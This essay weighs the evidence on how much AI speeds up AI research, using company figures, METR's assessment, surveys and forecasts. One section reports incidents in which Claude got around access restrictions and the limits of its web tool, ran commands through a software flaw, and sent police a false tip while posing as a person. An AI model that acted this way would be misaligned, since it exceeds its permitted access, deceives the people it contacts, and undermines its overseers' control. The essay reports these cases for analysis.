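Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI does. The figures leave little doubt that AI helps a great deal, but it is harder to tell how much faster the models improve as a result, because most of the figures measure code, spending or opinions instead of progress.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

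Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote only a few percent of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity. An agent can write 300 lines of code where a careful programmer would write 100. Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of 1,000, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have had an engineer spend four years on these fixes, so they did not save it that much time.

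A more useful measure is the share of work that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights tasks by human working time so that many trivial tasks don't inflate the figure, but some of the ratings used to calculate it come from Claude.

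If that 26% took people no time, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work, because 1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35. The true gain could be smaller, since supervision takes time, or larger, since Claude also speeds up work that people lead.

Anthropic's records also suggest that Claude needs less correction than it did. On the most open-ended programming tasks, its success rate reached 76% in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Here too Claude is the grader, with a separate copy judging whether each session succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another until it found the cause, finishing in about two hours what would normally take a person two or three days.

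### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how much its researchers use AI. Its September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), says the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The Rundown AI's summary of the second *Research acceleration* report (2026), from November, gives a median of $2,400 a day for October. The heaviest users reached $23,000, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The median rose fourfold in about two months, which fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

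Agents now also run for far more hours than OpenAI's research staff work. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. In October, it averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day.

The share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026, according to a company announcement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. This growth is hard to interpret without the starting level, because the share could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

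Spending and running time measure how much researchers use AI, and both increase even when an agent works all night on an approach that fails. Success rates come closer to measuring what researchers get from that use. OpenAI estimated how often agents completed assigned tasks without human intervention.

| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
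| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but at only 25% of complex tasks in writing inference code, the software that runs finished models.

OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so the higher success rate may partly reflect researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. If agents always succeeded at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks, raising the share of monitoring tasks from one in ten to four in ten would lift the overall success rate from about 31% to 47% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI would have to give agents the same set of tasks every month to measure how much the agents themselves improved.

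The September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over the previous six months. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI also had far more computing power by then, so AI cannot account for the whole increase.

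Other evidence suggests that agents have started to contribute ideas. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement, and they credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate important insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage. These are a few accounts from inside one company, and nobody has published how many successful ideas came from AI.

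### Asking researchers how much faster they work

The most quoted figure for how much AI increases researchers' output comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 members of Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, to exclude work that was worth doing only because AI made it easier. Anthropic expects that the true increase was somewhat smaller.

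Other surveys found smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a May 2026 METR survey in which technical workers reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. If a team lost 40% of its members, each remaining member would have to do about 1.7 times as much to keep the team's output the same. That is within METR's range and well below Anthropic's figure, although a question about a hypothetical trade is a rough way to measure productivity.

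A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 gives a strong reason to distrust such estimates. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

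The slowdown is out of date, because the programmers used tools from early 2025 that were far weaker than today's agents. But people may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, about two thirds of what they believed. An error of the same proportion would reduce Anthropic's fourfold uplift to 2.7-fold. Nobody knows whether people who use much better tools misjudge their effect as badly. The effect may even have become harder to judge, since someone who has not written code for months has little recent experience of working without AI.

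Even an accurate figure for uplift would not show how much faster AI improves, because research also needs chips. If labour has a third of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and chips can partly replace people, a fourfold uplift multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6 (the cube root of 4).

### How much faster models are improving

METR tried to measure the result directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

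Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate of two years' progress in one year comes from this ratio.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

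METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now. METR's figure of 80% for AI's share is a guess, because it had no comparable company without AI to measure against. If that figure is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI has added about 70% to the old pace.

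A benchmark score can also rise without a matching gain in research ability, because benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers, which are the easiest for companies to train models to do. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks for this reason. Its finding is still stronger evidence than lines of code or opinions, because it concerns the models that the research produced.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

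The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but Anthropic has promised in its safety policy to act on the figure of 2. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

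According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. For companies whose supply of chips keeps growing, this finding weakens the claim that the self-improvement loop is about to stall. It does not show that acceleration could continue with a fixed supply of chips.

### Research without a score to beat

AI performs best when it has a number to improve. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues note the same pattern in recent company reports, where AI usually beats people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem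 but seldom solves complex debugging problems.

Most tests of research ability share a limitation that *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes. To mark an agent's work automatically, the test's designers need something to compare it with, such as a published paper or a score that an expert has already achieved. Somebody has therefore already shown that the question has an answer and how to recognise one, whereas a researcher at the frontier knows neither of these things in advance.

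Good ideas may not lead to good research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but less feasible. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers rated the finished human projects higher. The models in that experiment are now old, and the review found no later results for the same test.

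In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised a "shadow evaluation" to test AI agents on research that has no fixed score. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and that paper's authors review the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

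The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using AI models, further credit for chips, and full internet access. The agent did all the engineering without human help. The authors rejected both of its papers.

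| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents understood the questions and proposed approaches close to the authors' own, so originality was not the main problem. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, found no effect, and presented that as a substantial result. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They stopped with hours left and less than half of the $3,000 spent.

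The agents asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of designing better experiments.

The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the software around the model had caused the failures. Nearly all the same failures appeared. Researchers at AI companies who left agents alone for a week with questions like these would probably get a lot of competent engineering and little new knowledge.

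Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. Two prominent sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, helped lead the study, but the team released the reviews and most of the other materials so that others can judge. The agents' low use of their budget and the abandoned aims do not depend on the reviewers' preferences.

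A more important limitation is that both companies have released stronger models since the August preprint. The team plans to repeat the test with newer models. The test also measures whether AI can do a whole project alone. A person who checked on the agents once a day could have told them to use real data or to start again, so the failures don't rule out a large benefit to researchers who supervise agents closely.

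Anthropic has some evidence that AI is improving at this kind of judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher did. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the result does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. The improvement between models is more informative, but choosing a better next step is a smaller judgement than recognising that a week's work has been on the wrong track.

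### Is the contribution large enough to sustain acceleration?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to relate uplift to self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. Acceleration sustains itself if the following product is greater than 1:

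r × (growth in research effort per point) × (points gained per unit of growth in software efficiency) > 1

They set r, the returns to research effort, at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. For the last term they use 6.5, based on data on how scores rise with training compute. At that value, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × 0.69, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2).

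When r is 1, research effort has to double every time software efficiency doubles to keep progress at a steady pace. The 4.5 points that come with each doubling of efficiency must therefore double research effort, which requires about 15% more effort per point (1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.15). If moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised Anthropic's research productivity by more than 15%, the company would meet the condition.

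To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from early 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI made engineers faster. They use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll, although they think it is very likely too high. A fourfold gain over 16 points is one doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. Since that is less than 15%, they conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself.

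The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software is improving. The paper also lists an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, but does not use it in the formula. The table uses that estimate and leaves everything else unchanged. The first row is the paper's own calculation, and the other rows are new calculations that use its method.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r | Extra research effort needed per point | Is 9% enough? |
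|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | No |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% | No |
| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% | Borderline |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | Yes |

With the tenfold estimate of yearly growth in software efficiency, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% uplift is consistent with self-sustaining acceleration. The argument that the loop is too weak because 9% is below 15% therefore depends on software efficiency growing less than about sevenfold a year.

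But the reversal may not hold either, because the estimate of research effort leaves out the work of AI agents. If research effort has grown more than about 3.7-fold a year instead of threefold, 9% per point is again too little, even with tenfold software progress. OpenAI's use of coding agents has grown so quickly that this is quite possible.

The uplift may also be lower than fourfold. At the 7% threshold, researchers would need an uplift of at least 3.2-fold over the 16 points. METR's survey found less than that, and correcting Anthropic's poll for an error as large as the one in the 2025 trial reduces its figure to 2.7-fold. At the 15% threshold, researchers would need almost 12-fold, far more than any survey has found.

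The most serious problem is that the comparison treats uplift for people as if it were growth in total research effort, which Cunningham and colleagues point out is usually smaller. If labour has a third of the weight, the fourfold uplift raises research effort by only about 3% per point, well below either threshold. METR's assessment also implies a gain of roughly 3% per point over 16 points, if AI has added about 70% to the pace of progress and that pace rises in proportion to research effort.

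However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent increase. Suppose the first 12 points brought one doubling of productivity and the last four brought another. The latest gain would then be 17% per point, above both thresholds, although it would fall to about 6% if labour had a third of the weight. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. They also combine figures for two models, since staff reported the fourfold uplift for Mythos Preview and the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8.

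On balance, this evidence indicates that AI still contributed too little to research in 2026 for progress to keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, and it could disappear within a few generations of models if each new point of capability adds more to research than the last.

### The data that would settle it

AI companies already hold most of the missing numbers. The table draws on a list of requests by Cunningham and colleagues.

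| What companies could publish | What outsiders have now | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024 | Uncertain estimates | Whether software efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year, and so whether the threshold is nearer 15% or 7% |
| Spending on AI agents as a share of the research budget | Figures for use at customer prices, and growth without a starting level | How quickly research effort is really growing |
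| Total research spending each year, with an index of input prices | Compute spending at several companies, for single years | The returns to research effort inside each company |
| Researchers and engineers, counted separately and by seniority | Mostly total staff numbers | How much of the growth in effort comes from people |
| Software efficiency measured on models of several sizes | A few outside experiments on small models | Whether progress would continue without larger training runs |
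| Share of technical advances that came from AI | Interviews and anecdotes | Whether AI contributes ideas as well as labour |
| Research output of teams given stronger or weaker models at random | Surveys | How much research effort each point of capability adds |

The measurement in the last row would fill the largest gap in the evidence. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare what they achieved after a few months. Models one point apart would be too close, because a 15% difference could easily get lost in the ordinary variation between teams. If the models were five points apart, teams with the newest one would achieve about twice as much if each point added 15%, about 50% more if it added 9%, and only 16% more if it added 3%.

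Companies have a commercial reason to keep such numbers private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it redacted information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Confidential inspection avoids this problem but has not produced a clear answer so far. METR saw the redacted evidence and still thought that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

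## How far forecasts and expert opinion can be trusted

Outside estimates and confidential inspection have not settled how much AI speeds up its own development, so funders and governments also rely on what informed people expect. An opinion is useful if the person knows something others don't or has forecast well before, but it must also address the funder's question.

### What 25 researchers expected

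In August and September 2025, Severin Field interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the automation of their own work. He and his coauthors had invited 182 people (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Seven of the 25 worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other technology firms and nonprofits.

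Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Twenty called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, yet 16 voiced doubts about explosive growth at some point. At least 11 must have done both, which suggests that many of them thought automated AI research was dangerous even if it might not lead to explosive growth.

In 18 interviews, people worried that automated research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 that laws, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. In six, they mentioned a single company or country pulling permanently ahead. The paper's abstract lists concentration of power among the most frequent concerns, but the counts in its results do not support this.

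Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's inability to produce original ideas or to tell good ideas from bad ones. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports three explanations from interviewees for the split: people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies, those inside have watched progress beat expectations, and the companies answer to investors, who reward bold promises.

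Under the second explanation, company researchers' views deserve some extra weight because they see new models months before anyone else. But they have only seen progress while the supply of chips was growing quickly. Their experience is therefore much better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips.

The counts do not show what share of AI researchers hold each view. People who find the subject important were probably more willing to talk about it, and ten of the 25 interviewees came through recommendations or through contacts made at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. The interviewer also defined automated research broadly, as any AI able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, which AI already does.

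### The odds of a threefold speed-up

METR (2025), with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). The main question was how likely it was that the pace of AI progress would triple for two years at some point before 2029.

METR measured progress in effective compute, which combines more computing power with better algorithms. A model trained with twice the computing power and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute. The pace of progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. For example, if it grew tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow 1,000-fold a year for two years.

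The experts gave a tripling of the pace of AI progress a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. METR then asked how the answers would change if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

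The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every such event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap stayed wide even when both groups assumed progress had become ten times faster. These answers give funders almost no guidance on how dangerous acceleration would be.

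With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one person changing their answer can shift it. METR calls the results only suggestive. A tripling could also come partly from buying chips faster, so the question does not isolate the effect of self-improvement, although both groups thought a sharp acceleration in chips was unlikely.

Since then, METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That does not settle the forecast, because METR used a different baseline. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was probably already improving faster than in earlier years. If progress in that period was 1.5 times as fast as in 2018–2024, a further 1.9-fold speed-up makes it about 2.9 times as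 fast, almost a tripling. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, the result is 2.1. Neither figure is measured in effective compute, and the faster pace would have to last two years. A tripling looks more likely than it did in 2025, but it is still uncertain.

### An AI that builds its successor

The best-known forecast of 2026 came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a chance of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% by the end of 2027. He thinks failure to reach this point by the end of 2028 would reveal a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI.

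Clark based the estimate mainly on public test results. In one test, AI agents refine small language models to improve the models' scores. By April, the best agents had reached 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions the models' own developers had refined. In another, agents reproduce the results of published research, and their best score rose from about 21% to more than 95% in 15 months. Clark believes AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to, because most progress comes from enlarging systems that work and fixing whatever breaks.

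This forecast covers full automation, the second of the four claims about self-improvement, but not whether progress would then accelerate by itself. The imaginary company's progress could slow down even if AI did all of its research. Clark allows for something similar in his essay, where he expects uncreative AI systems to be able to improve themselves, but more slowly than creative ones.

The chance of self-sustaining acceleration is Clark's forecast multiplied by the chance that acceleration follows automation. Forethought's rough estimate of that second chance, for software alone, was 50%, which would make the combined chance 30%. The chance of years of progress within months would be lower still. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Clark as expecting that "if anything, the speed will accelerate further", but he gives no probability for this and does not say whether it would continue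 without more chips.

### Forecasts that came too early and too late

The earliest forecasts were too bold. I. J. Good guessed 1978, which was decades too early, and the Singularity Institute never built the self-improving system it was founded to build. General-purpose AI came from large companies training ever larger neural networks. The leap within weeks or hours that Yudkowsky thought possible has not happened. Events fit Christiano's forecast better, since people are using AI systems that are mediocre researchers before anyone has superb ones. A sudden leap could still come, because no AI system yet improves itself without people.

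Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) show the same pattern in a large panel of experts.

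| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026 |
| Expert panel, late 2025: AI scores 14% on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030 | An OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Expert panel, spring 2026: by the end of the year, AI succeeds 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours | A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed |
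| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | They reached $100 billion by July |

The programming result amounts to only five problems out of 15, so it is less impressive than it looks. The mathematics result is harder to dismiss. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had estimated a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

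Company leaders' forecasts were more accurate than their reputation suggests. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. The cautious forecasters were right about the economy, since AI has yet to have a large effect on output or employment.

These results should make people wary of confident claims that AI will not learn to do something. They are much weaker evidence for an intelligence explosion, because nearly all of them concern tests with clear answers or sales of AI products. Nobody has a record of forecasting self-sustaining acceleration, since it has never happened. Short-term accuracy doesn't show whose long-term forecasts are right either. Epoch AI found that forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted developments in 2025 about as well as those who expected it later.

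### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public forecast of an intelligence explosion. It describes how automated programming and then automated research could lead to superintelligence. The forecasters chose 2027 as the single most likely year, although their median dates were somewhat later.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, put progress during 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. Its largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. This is a good record for such a specific forecast, but the scenario sets the intelligence explosion in 2027, so its most important predictions can't be checked yet.

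These forecasts have also changed a lot within months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a harder milestone would be reached in 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029.

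Their biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, from which they calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The forecast may have been wrong, METR's estimate may be too high, or both.

Suppose a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance. METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real, and 20% of the time if it were not, because of a misleading baseline or a quirk of the benchmarks. After reading the report, the forecaster should raise the chance to about 14%:

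0.04 × 0.8 ÷ (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2) = 0.14

The 80% and 20% are invented, and Lifland and colleagues had other evidence, such as Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. They also look for mistakes in their model that would explain the surprise. But anyone who accepts the new estimate almost in full must conclude that the old forecast deserved very little trust, and the new dates come partly from the same model. That model gives later dates when Lifland and colleagues also assume that AI was speeding up progress only 1.2-fold in May.

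Other people changed their minds because of the same report. Ajeya Cotra calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects several more revised forecasts, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because these revisions rest largely on the same report, a funder who sees five forecasters shorten their timelines in one month may count one piece of evidence as five. Outsiders also cannot see much of the evidence behind the report.

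### Who gains from being believed

AI companies have reasons to promote predictions of AI self-improvement. Investors will pay more for a company that might soon have millions of automated researchers, and a government that expects an intelligence explosion is more likely to consult the companies that could cause it. Axios describes Anthropic as a company whose identity is "wrapped around warning the world about AI risk", so it also gains influence when people take its warnings seriously.

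Safety organisations depend to varying degrees on the prediction of an intelligence explosion, and donors give more when they think time is short. Researchers who have spent years preparing for an explosion would find it hard to decide that it isn't coming. Critics have commitments too, since a writer known for calling AI overhyped is embarrassed when it succeeds. In Field's interviews, one academic said that people who raise the subject at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared for their funding. Some of the doubt among academics may therefore come from caution about their careers.

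A motive for making a claim doesn't refute it. People have motives both for predicting self-improvement and for denying it, and the prediction and its denial can't both be false. But a motive can make a statement less informative. If a company would announce early signs of self-improvement whether or not it had seen any, its announcement should make an investor neither more nor less doubtful. The investor needs evidence that would have come out differently if the claim were false.

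An organisation can also have conflicting motives, which makes it hard to guess how its statements are biased. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. This could impress investors, but companies also tell prospective shareholders about possible problems to protect themselves from lawsuits. Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to more safety work, which gives it a reason to find that it has not done so. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

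Independent reviewers can find faults in a developer's method without knowing whether its staff had a motive to understate the risk. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

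METR is a safety organisation, and its work would matter less if AI stopped improving. The best protection against its biases, as against anyone's, is to publish enough data for a sceptic to repeat the analysis. Where companies will not allow that, Field suggests that the US government regularly interview company researchers anonymously to learn what they expect, separately from what their employers say in public.

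## What should change if the feedback loop is weak

Funders and governments may not have to decide which forecasters to trust before they act. They could take the position that most safety work is worth doing whether or not AI progress accelerates, which falls between putting self-improvement first and thinking it gets too much attention. Coefficient Giving takes roughly this view of its own grants.

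A model that can break into a hospital's computers is just as dangerous to patients whether human engineers built it over three years or AI agents built it in a month. The danger depends on what the model can do, what access people give it and how well the hospital has protected itself. Faster development gives the hospital less time to prepare, but most of the preparations are the same. Interpretability, misuse prevention and most model testing would still be useful even if AI never did any research.

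### Two problems that need no acceleration

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considers the behaviour much less severe than the security incidents it reported in July and September.

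Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders and submitted a false tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model presented itself as someone who might know about the case, and that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

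Haiku models are Anthropic's small, cheap ones, and this one was already nine months old. It needed only a loose instruction and internet access to cause trouble, so the same thing could happen again even if AI never improved. Anthropic's remedy was simply to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

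The false tip arguably calls for more careful testing rather than a whole field of research. But two of Anthropic's four categories involve a model finding a way around a restriction, and this behaviour becomes more dangerous as people give models more access.

The other case comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency for protection against hacking. In September, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By 24 November, the agency had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that directs AI agents to search for weaknesses and exploit them, which its developers had made for organisations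 to test their own defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

The agency found that none of the weaknesses were new. The agents worked faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply than human attackers. They ran on open models, which anyone can download, or on models accessed through illegal resellers. Such attacks would therefore continue even if every leading company stopped developing AI. The agency thinks that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

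These cases support the view that safety work is worth doing at any speed of progress, but they don't show how much of each kind to do. A funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between cybersecurity and research on verifying treaties, and the best choice depends partly on how AI progresses. That view can also become an excuse for carrying on as before.

### Three ways AI could progress

If the feedback loop is weak, AI helps with AI research and may do most of it, but progress keeps speeding up only if companies add chips or people. In a narrow acceleration, AI improves faster and faster at tasks whose results a machine can check quickly, such as programming, mathematics and some kinds of hacking, while its other abilities improve at about the usual pace. A broad acceleration also includes the abilities that most of the economy and government depend on, such as planning, managing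 people and judging evidence.

The three worlds differ in what AI can do, but its effects could lag behind its abilities. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI with superhuman general abilities might not greatly speed up technological progress, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains that don't exist yet. One world can also turn into another, since a narrow acceleration may spread to broader abilities or end when nothing is left to improve.

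| Kind of work | Weak loop | Narrow acceleration | Broad acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
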